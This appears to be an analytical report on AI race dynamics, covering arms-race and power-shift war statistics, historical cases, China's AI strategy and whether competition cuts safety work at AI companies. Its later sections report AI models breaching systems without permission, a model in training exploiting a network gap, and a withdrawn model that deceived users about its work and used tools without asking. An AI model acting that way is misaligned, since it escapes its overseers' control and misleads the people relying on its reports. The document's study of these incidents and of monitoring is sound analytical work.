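Such spreading is slow. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) notes that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. AI will similarly need many complementary investments. If power shifts as slowly, the theory of preventive war becomes much less alarming. Suppose that the two sides can bargain once a year and that war would destroy a fifth of the prize, so that Powell's threshold for attack is a 25-point fall in the chance of winning between one bargain and the next. A fall of 50 points over twenty years comes to 2.5 points a year, which a rising country could easily make up for with concessions. The same fall over eighteen months comes to about 33 points a year, which is above the threshold, so the declining country would attack.

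Much therefore depends on how fast AI is progressing, and METR's estimate seriously weakens the sceptics' case. Arbel and Tokson doubted in May 2026 that AI able to improve itself would bring a durable lead, because returns on research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would run short. On METR's measure, at least, progress has sped up. Faster progress also means that a lead of the same number of months is a larger lead in capability. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a developer six months ahead had a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as its pursuer's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is more than three times as long.

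The point about leaks still holds, since a pursuer who copies the leader speeds up too. Ding's argument also partly holds. Time horizons on software tasks don't show how fast an army can buy drones or a steelworks can replace its furnaces, and Rendall and colleagues note that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. But unlike electric motors, which couldn't help managers redesign a factory, AI agents can do some of the work of their own adoption, such as rewriting a company's old software. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Slow diffusion is therefore a decent reason to expect the balance of industrial power to change gradually, but a poor one for worrying less about cyberattacks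 or AI research, where a new model can be put to use almost at once.

Arbel and Tokson doubt the value of winning the race, but they also think that racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it would be like running towards a brick wall. On that point they agree with people who see the race itself as the main danger. Their doubts about the value of winning also support that view, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more care when they mind less about losing, and a country that expects to catch up within a year has less reason to mind.

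### The story that makes itself true

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race carries its own risks, separate from those of a real race or of somebody winning one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their warning and adds that even a "mere narrative" makes precautions, cooperation and dialogue less likely. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Americans who spend more because they think China is racing may provoke the race they feared. This is a form of Jervis's spiral that can start with a story instead of a weapon.

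Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now blames American actors for almost all of the story, also co-wrote a paper about its origins with Liu and others. In her article for Transformer, Liu traces American fears to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead.

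The idea of a race has also been used to justify both selling chips to China and refusing to sell them, so it explains very little. The Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because officials feared that China might reach AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and they talk of winning by selling American technology as widely as possible.

Liu's best evidence that such talk does harm comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist who was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That is a single conversation, but it shows how the spiral could work, because colleagues can quote the American president against a Chinese official who wants to slow down.

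The commercial motives that Liu describes are a reason to check the companies' claims about China, not to reject them, because companies can profit from a true story as easily as from an invented one. Calling the race a fiction also doesn't mean that little is at stake. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point let the leading country turn its advantage into a lasting global one. In his view, the fiction is that China is already racing for that.

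### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke said that China did not appear to be racing to AGI. Most of the Chinese government's influential advisers thought that current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project. Its plans were about getting AI into ordinary businesses, so that the economy could move away from low-cost exports. The race to AGI was real, they wrote, but it was between American companies.

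Liu adds that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The country's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology useful in many industries more than a machine smarter than any person. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state-led sprint would require. The absence of such an effort is better evidence than official documents, because a government can leave its ambitions out of a plan more easily than it can hide a vast computing project.

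There are also signs that China wants to lead in advanced AI. In October 2018, Xi ordered China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, though Liu finds the wording cautious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

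On balance, the public evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Chinese state but is less clear about Chinese companies. It is harder to say why the state has held back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, China may be running a different race because it lacks the chips and money for the American one. An advocate of export controls could read that as proof that the controls work, and would expect China to join the American race if it got the chips.

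Rapid progress makes the evidence about China age quickly, though it doesn't affect the question of who started the story of a race. Advisers who thought in 2025 that AGI was a long way off were judging much weaker models, and tenfold growth in a year could change their minds whatever anyone in Washington says. If Beijing then began a crash programme, that alone wouldn't show whether the Americans who had warned of a race had foreseen it or, as Ó hÉigeartaigh could argue, had caused it.

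## Do arms races or shifts in power cause wars? The historical record

Nobody has yet fought a war over AI, so people who predict one have to argue from older rivalries, and their conclusions depend heavily on which they pick. The peacemakers of 1919 agreed with Lord Grey that arming had led to the First World War, and they made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. Twenty years later the opposite lesson looked obvious, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Hitler. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts how peace campaigners cited the first lesson during the Cold War and hawks cited the second. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to improve on arguing from single examples by counting many cases.

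### Disputes with and without an arms race

Wallace (1979) started the modern debate in *Arms Races and Escalation* by counting how many of 99 serious disputes between great powers became wars. Scharre later borrowed his definition of an arms race. For each dispute, Wallace multiplied the rates at which the two countries' militaries had been growing beforehand, so a high score should mean that both had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

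Other researchers soon criticized Wallace's method. His score multiplied the rates at which two countries armed, so it could count one country's build-up as a race. Two countries that each arm at 10% a year score 100, but so do two that arm at 25% and 4%, and Wallace himself considered 4% normal. Miller (2025), who reviews the debate for students, adds that Wallace never published his measure and that nobody could reproduce it. Wallace also split the world wars into separate wars between pairs of countries, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years after the fighting had begun elsewhere. As a result, a few decisions to go to war in 1914 and 1939 were counted as many separate cases that appeared to support his conclusion.

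Diehl (1983) tried to replicate the result, but most of it disappeared. Only 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of 73 without one. If arms races made no difference, about 2 of the 13 should have become wars, so 3 is no evidence that arms races lead to war.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the competing measures of an arms race on the competing lists of disputes. She found a link with war in every combination, and the link remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars, when about six would have if the two were unrelated. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand. Miller has since repeated the test with 2,324 confrontations between rival states, counting those that killed at least 1,000 people as wars, but warns that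 the measure of military build-ups is still provisional.

| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Leaving Wallace aside, about a quarter of disputes that follow an arms race become wars, which is two or three times the usual rate. An arms race is therefore a real warning sign, but a weak one, because most of these disputes still ended without a war, and in Miller's data 180 of the 200 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

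The link between arms races and war also seems to have held mostly before nuclear weapons. Sample later found that it was much weaker after 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the most expensive arms race in history and never openly fought each other. This could mean that nuclear weapons make arms races safe, or that the two countries were lucky, and one long rivalry isn't enough evidence to tell which.

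### Arming as a symptom

A study that starts from disputes leaves out any arms race that deterred both sides from having one. To avoid this problem, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races without considering whether a dispute had followed. They then examined rival states from 1816 to 1993 and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is evidence against the old maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war.

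A correlation between arms races and war doesn't prove that arming causes war. Countries that hate each other buy weapons and also fight, so hatred could explain both. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers had not yet established whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

An invented example shows how a spurious link between arms races and war could arise. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter rivals, 40% of which become wars, and 100 between mild rivals, 10% of which do. Arming has no effect on these rates, but bitter rivals arm before 60 of their disputes and mild rivals before only 10 of theirs. Then 25 of the 70 disputes with an arms race become wars (36%), compared with 25 of the 130 without one (19%). Arming appears to nearly double the risk of war, but only because bitter rivals are more likely both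 to arm and to fight.

Gibler and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing rivals only with other rivals, and by using a statistical model that separates the causes of disputes from the causes of war. Arms races were still associated with both disputes and war. But some rivalries are much more bitter than others, and bitterness is hard to measure, so it may well explain part of the association.

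Britain's naval race with France and Russia fits the idea that political disputes matter more than weapons. In 1889 Britain announced that its navy would match the next two largest combined, hoping to deter others from competing. France and Russia built more ships in response, and Britain then planned still more, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Richardson's equations describe this kind of exchange, but it did not lead to war. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in 1914 it fought on their side.

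### Counting shifts in power

Research on power shifts draws on fewer cases. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler looked at the strongest states over successive periods from the late nineteenth century. Of 20 observations, 10 involved one state overtaking another, and 5 of those 10 led to a major war. None of the other 10 did. On this evidence, an overtaking was necessary but not sufficient for a major war. With only five wars, though, reclassifying one or two would change the result considerably.

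Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), doubted that war is especially likely at the moment a rising state overtakes its rival. They argued that a rising state should press for concessions whenever it can get them, whether it has 70% of its rival's strength or 130%, and that its rival should grant them along the way, so grievances never build up enough to cause a great war. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it dislikes the existing arrangements, tolerates risk and expects to lose little by fighting.

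Once the great wars had begun, few people expected the losses to be small. Kim and Morrow explain this by arguing that such wars start small and spread. The Thirty Years' War began as a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War as an Austrian attack on Serbia, and the Second as a German attack on Poland, and other powers then joined in. On this account, a shift in power can start a small war, but the war grows into a large one only through alliances and connected quarrels. Kim and Morrow also found that researchers have to count allies' support when they measure a country's strength. A declining state often looks for allies, which can delay when its rival actually overtakes it.

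Most of these tests measure the power states had at the time, but the theory of preventive war is about the power leaders expected their rivals to have later. Nobody recorded those expectations year by year, so Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a statistical forecast of each state's future power as a stand-in. They found that when a state's forecast chance of winning a future war went up, other states became more likely to start a war against it. Of the studies here, this one offers the most direct statistical support for the theory, as long as leaders' expectations resembled the forecasts.

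### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known statistic in this debate comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which sets out the evidence behind his 2017 book *Destined for War*, lists sixteen occasions in the past 500 years when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. Many readers took this to mean that the United States and China have a 75% chance of going to war.

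The list can't support that conclusion, or even the weaker one that rising powers make war more likely. Every case on it has a rising power, so there are no cases without one for comparison. Allison also chose countries that were already at odds. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, likens this to picking out the most aggressive men in a bar, counting how many get into fights, and applying the result to any two strong people.

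Allison also had considerable discretion in choosing his cases. Researchers at New York University who tried to replicate the project noted that it never formally defined a "rising" or a "ruling" power. A 2019 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that he included Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but not Prussia's challenge to Austria. Prussia and Austria went to war in 1866, so including them would have helped his argument, but without a definition nobody can tell which cases belong.

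Allison's project has been considering fourteen more cases, seven of which ended in war. Hanania adds these to the original 12 wars in 16 cases to get 19 wars in 30. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 16 tosses about 4% of the time, and at least 19 times in 30 about 10% of the time, so the longer list is much weaker evidence that war is more likely than peace. One of the seven cases since 1950 ended in war. Allison agrees that his cases are too few for social scientists to derive laws from, but he wrote in The Atlantic that, on the historical record, war between the United States and China is "more likely than not".

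The cases are more useful individually than as statistics because they show different causes at work. In the 1520s Francis I of France encouraged allies to invade Habsburg lands to reverse the rise of Charles V, which is roughly what the theory of preventive war predicts. A century later Sweden attacked the Habsburgs, even though Sweden was the rising power. The Habsburg general Wallenstein had planned a Baltic fleet that he seems to have considered purely defensive, but the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus saw it as a threat. That looks more like Jervis's spiral. In 1494 Portugal and Spain avoided war by dividing the newly found lands between them. Neither could easily afford to fight, and the pope backed the settlement by threatening excommunication, which for a short time gave the two rivals something like an authority above them.

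War was also more common in the cases that involved alliances. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* counts war in nine of those ten cases and in three of the other six. Sixteen cases are a small sample for this comparison, as they are for Allison's, but the pattern is consistent with Kim and Morrow's account of how small wars grow.

### Dangers that governments avoided

Both kinds of study can miss dangerous cases that governments headed off. A government that expects to be bombed over a weapons programme may cancel the programme, hide it or give it up in return for concessions. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships, which ended a building race before anyone could find out whether it would lead to war. Suppose ten states could each rise quickly, and three of them would be attacked if they did. If those three hold back and the other seven rise, historians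 will find seven rapid rises and no wars, and may decide that rapid rises are harmless.

The statistics may therefore understate how dangerous a race or a shift would be to a government that ignored the danger. Allison's list may overstate the danger, because people remember the rivalries that ended badly. Nobody knows how large either error is, which is a good reason not to use any of these percentages as a forecast for the United States and China.

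It is also a reason to look closely at individual decisions, where letters and minutes show what leaders feared and which options they rejected.

### Two races before 1914

People who fear arms races and people who fear power shifts both cite the First World War as evidence. The race most people have in mind is between the British and German navies, which began with German navy laws in 1898 and 1900. But 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) ends its account in 1912, two years before the war. By then Britain had kept its lead, Germany was turning its money back to its army, and relations between the two countries were, if anything, improving. The naval race helped push Britain towards France and Russia, so it affected who fought in 1914, but it is hard to see it as the reason they fought that summer.

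On land, by contrast, the continental powers in Richardson's figures were still speeding up their arms buildups. In 1913 Germany passed the largest peacetime increase in its army's history, and France lengthened military service from two years to three. Russia then adopted a "Great Programme" that would enlarge its army by about 40% by 1917, while French loans paid for railways towards the German border. Germany's war plan allowed about six weeks to defeat France before Russia could deploy its full army, so faster Russian trains would ruin the plan.

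In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. By Jagow's later account, Moltke wanted a preventive war while Germany still had a reasonable chance of winning. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also dreaded Russia's growth, and in July he backed Austria against Serbia knowing that Russia might intervene.

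If the two sides had armed equally fast and expected to stay level, Moltke would have had no reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917. He feared the change in relative strength that Russian arming was causing. To that extent, 1914 supports the view that the shift is the main danger. But the race brought the shift forward. Russia's population and industry were growing anyway, and that growth might have worried Berlin for decades without giving it a deadline. The new regiments and railways created one, and Russia ordered them partly in reply to Germany's own arms increase. Restraint in 1912 and 1913 might have given German generals less to fear. It is a little artificial to ask whether the race or the shift caused the war, because each side's arming created the shift that the other feared.

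There are good reasons to doubt even that Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing power. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany could have attacked then with much better odds than in 1914, but it did not. Not all prominent Germans thought time was against them, either. In 1911 the industrialist Hugo Stinnes argued that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. Historians still disagree about whether Berlin wanted a war with Russia in 1914 or gambled that Russia would back down.

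The case is also a poor test of theories, because many of them fit it. Allison treats Germany as the rising power, and Copeland treats it as the declining one. Both have a point, since Germany was gaining on Britain while Russia was gaining on Germany.

### Moscow, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. The feared shift in power was not enough to bring on an attack, though some Americans wanted one. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the capacity of any country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons before that country got far enough to be a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was for a time willing to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international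 control of the bomb.

The attack would have been very hard to carry out. The United States had 9 bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. It had also sent most of its wartime army home. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. A president who ordered an attack would have started a third world war without being sure of preventing the Soviet bomb.

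Washington also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953, but the first Soviet test came the next month. A government that thinks it has four years can put off a decision as grave as whether to start a preventive war, and by the time Washington learned its estimate was wrong, the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

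Moral objections mattered as well, though it is hard to say how much. In 1950 the policy paper NSC-68 rejected a preventive war partly because it probably wouldn't work, and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. Since there were both moral and military reasons for restraint, we can't tell from this episode what the government would have done if its generals had promised a quick and certain victory.

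### Lop Nur, 1963 to 1964

In the early 1960s China was working on a bomb, and this time the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy was alarmed enough to seek Soviet help. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about ways to limit the Chinese programme, including Soviet action or Soviet acceptance of American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, but American officials went on studying sabotage and air strikes.

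Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He thought a few Chinese bombs would barely change the military balance, because China would remain far weaker than the United States and would risk destruction if it used them. Bombing would delay the programme by a few years at most. American planners couldn't be confident they had found all the important sites, and China might retaliate against its neighbours. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked and alone. They left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union, or of striking the sites if war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb at Lop Nur on 16 October, less than three weeks before an American election in which the president was running as the safer choice.

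The Americans held back for different reasons in the two cases. In the 1940s they expected a large shift but doubted that they could stop it without unacceptable losses. In 1964 they could probably have delayed the shift, but most of them decided it was small. Powell's theory predicts restraint in both situations. Neither government faced a change that looked both enormous and easy to prevent, so we can't conclude from these cases that a government facing one would hold back.

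### What carries over to AI

That missing combination is close to what Delaney fears about superintelligence. The nuclear record suggests that a government in that position would have many reasons to hesitate. It would have to know where the important work was happening, believe that the damage would last, and expect to survive the retaliation.

In both nuclear cases, however, the potential attacker was the stronger side, trying to keep an advantage. Much of the worry about AI is that the weaker side will attack to stop a rival from gaining one. Moltke's Germany is a closer parallel, as is Japan in 1904, which attacked Russia partly because the completed Trans-Siberian Railway would let Russia send more troops to East Asia. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute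 terms, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. If they are right, the 1940s are a better guide to AI than they first appear, and the risk that the leader will attack deserves as much attention as the risk that a follower will.

The findings about rivalry apply to AI better than the statistics on arms races do. Those statistics are based on numbers of soldiers and military budgets, which would leave out most spending on AI, while the findings about rivalry don't depend on the kind of weapon. If bitter relations cause much of the danger, an agreement over Taiwan might do more for peace than a small change in the speed of AI development.

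The long peace between the nuclear powers may also depend on conditions that AI could change. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that none of the Cold War's proxy conflicts grew into a war between great powers. They credit crisis management, which sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other and keep some distance from the fighters they sponsored, and understood which actions would risk a nuclear response. Kempkey and colleagues expect autonomous weapons and faster decisions to weaken some of these conditions, though AI might also help leaders manage crises. If leaders have less time than Kennedy and Khrushchev had, the calmer record since 1945 will be a less reliable guide to the future.

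## Does competition reduce safety work at AI companies?

AI companies, which have competed fiercely for several years while outsiders watched, provide the best evidence on whether rivals in a hurry build AI that they can't control. Old arms races can show whether rivals who build weapons end up fighting, but they can't answer this question.

Suppose a company skips a test and then loses control of its system. Its managers may have skipped the test because a competitor was about to release a better product. But they may also have been careless or not known that the system was dangerous, which could happen at a monopoly too. To blame competition, we have to know what the company would have done without competitors.

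Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without Anthropic, so evidence on whether competition reduces safety work has to be less direct. A company might admit that it lowered its standards because rivals were gaining on it, and companies have supplied some evidence of this kind. Internal records might show that a manager refused an engineer's proposed precaution to save time, but companies rarely publish them. Researchers could also run experiments in which some people face a rival and others don't, but they have barely started.

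### What the companies have put in writing

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it requires. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

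On 24 February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That commitment was part of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) presented the revised policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. One executive said more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Firstpost quotes the company as blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

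Anthropic gave up an explicit promise to stop and named its competitors as a reason, which is about as direct as evidence of a cause gets. But it was partly concerned about future competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, describes a scenario in which one developer pauses, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

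In its current policy, Anthropic does promise to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic clearly has such a model before anyone else, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have good protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the case that most worries opponents of racing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

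The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish regular reports on the risks of its models, have outsiders review some of those reports, and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals. Anthropic gave up the promise that could have delayed it the most and took on others that it can keep while competing, so the change was not simply a reduction in safety work.

Brundage counted Google DeepMind among the companies that may relax their safeguards if competitors do. In April 2026 Google revised Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers severe risks from its most powerful models. The revision added a tougher security standard, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The public might never learn of it if a rival's release influenced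 a decision there.

The reasoning behind such clauses works better for some dangers than for others. If anyone can download a model that helps make a biological weapon, one company prevents little by refusing to answer the same questions. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own system easier to control. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and a careful one has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 10.9%. If the careful developer becomes careless too, it rises to 19%. Anthropic could answer that a developer loses its influence over everyone else if it stops. That may be true, but it is hard to check.

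Blaming competitors also makes a company look better when it drops an expensive promise, and a company that only wanted to earn more could give the same explanation. The policies are good evidence that companies feel competitive pressure and plan around it, but they don't show how much safety work the same companies would have done without that pressure.

### What employees have said

When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. The shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, because OpenAI was automating more of its tests, and a computer can try far more attacks than a person can in the same time. But OpenAI wanted the automation partly to develop products faster, which is at least consistent with the worry that competition reduces safety work.

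Some employees have left AI companies over safety. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to shiny products. He was in a good position to know, having co-led the company's research on controlling superintelligence. But a company without rivals would also want to sell products, so his complaint is evidence about OpenAI's priorities more than about the effects of competition.

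On 28 July 2026, a much larger group of employees and senior executives asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, should that become necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of rival Safe Superintelligence.

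Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes two OpenAI employees who went beyond the letter. Leo Gao compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments might tolerate catastrophic risks because they feared falling behind.

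The signatories wrote to the government, which suggests they thought a company would lose something by slowing down alone. Otherwise, employees could have asked their own bosses to slow down, and some of the signatories were the bosses. Many of them presumably also own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, which makes the letter more credible. The same Axios article attributes about 40% of the stock market to hopes for AI. The letter doesn't show that a particular manager cancelled a particular test, however, and some signatories may fear the technology even if it arrives slowly.

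### What the accidents leave unexplained

The July break-in at Hugging Face was one of several security incidents. By mid-August, every major AI company had reported one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models also entered systems without permission, though they hadn't escaped; someone had given them internet access by mistake. Meta disclosed that its model had reached a real organisation during a test, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports, and Google confirmed a similar case in September.

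OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models could use tools. It has since extended the monitoring, removed shared services that attackers might exploit, and reduced standing access to its systems. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

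OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and says that the new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. These figures support the argument about racing, because a company that needs 120 chips to do what its rival does with 100 has an obvious reason to put off monitoring. Armstrong and colleagues made a similar assumption when they treated safety as a loss of speed.

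Competition gives companies a reason to cut safety work, but these incidents show only that the safeguards were inadequate, not that competition was the cause. OpenAI says it misjudged which work was dangerous, and Anthropic's staff set up a test incorrectly. Either mistake could happen at a company with no competitors, though both are more likely when engineers are rushed.

Accidents at all the leading AI companies don't help show whether competition contributed to them, because all the companies are racing and there is no unhurried developer to compare them with. They also train their models in similar ways, which could by itself explain similar accidents. The V-22 Osprey case was clearer because the public knows how many tests the programme planned, how many it ran, and that its manager was worried about a deadline.

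Lawyers may eventually find similar records at AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is still an allegation, and a company can prioritize growth without fearing its competitors.

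A later incident suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation. On 20 September, after OpenAI had spent weeks isolating its research computers from the internet, a model in training exploited a gap in the network's settings and got limited access, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI had slowed down and spent heavily on this problem without solving it, so at least part of the trouble seems to be that nobody yet knows how to contain these systems reliably.

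### Companies that slowed down anyway

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, so competition does leave some room for caution. In August it revealed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for the models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. After the breach on 20 September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

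That same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

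OpenAI held back a finished model when, on a simple view of the race, it had the most reason to release it. In thezvi's judgment, Anthropic had a clear edge at the top of the market. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI's decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that whichever company is behind will cut corners.

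There are less impressive explanations for these decisions. Altman said that OpenAI had cancelled the model in the "normal course" of business, because it would not have been good for users. Customers can tell when an assistant lies about its work, so the cancellation served both safety and profit. OpenAI also lost fairly little by it, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for its successors. Both pauses followed security failures that OpenAI could hardly have ignored. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were each slowing some of their work but not stopping.

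The pauses therefore show that competition doesn't always override safety, but not that it has no effect. A company without rivals might have paused for two months instead of two weeks. The stronger counter-evidence is that OpenAI has since made some of the delay routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that models now need a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and another before release, and that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases down. OpenAI would not have adopted these requirements if it had expected a few weeks' delay to ruin it.

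Companies may also have a business interest in safety that theorists of racing tend to leave out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several firms that build products on one developer's AI and compete for customers. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, then the firms choose their own safety investments, and then they decide how much to sell. Each firm's safety-related costs depend on its own investment, the developer's investment and the size of its sales. A firm that sells a lot can have more reason to invest in safety if the investment saves it money on every sale. This reasoning applies to harms the firm has to pay for, but much less to a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

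OpenAI and Anthropic have also given outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR much the same access as its own employees, and OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice; METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests; and Goodfire will study models during training.

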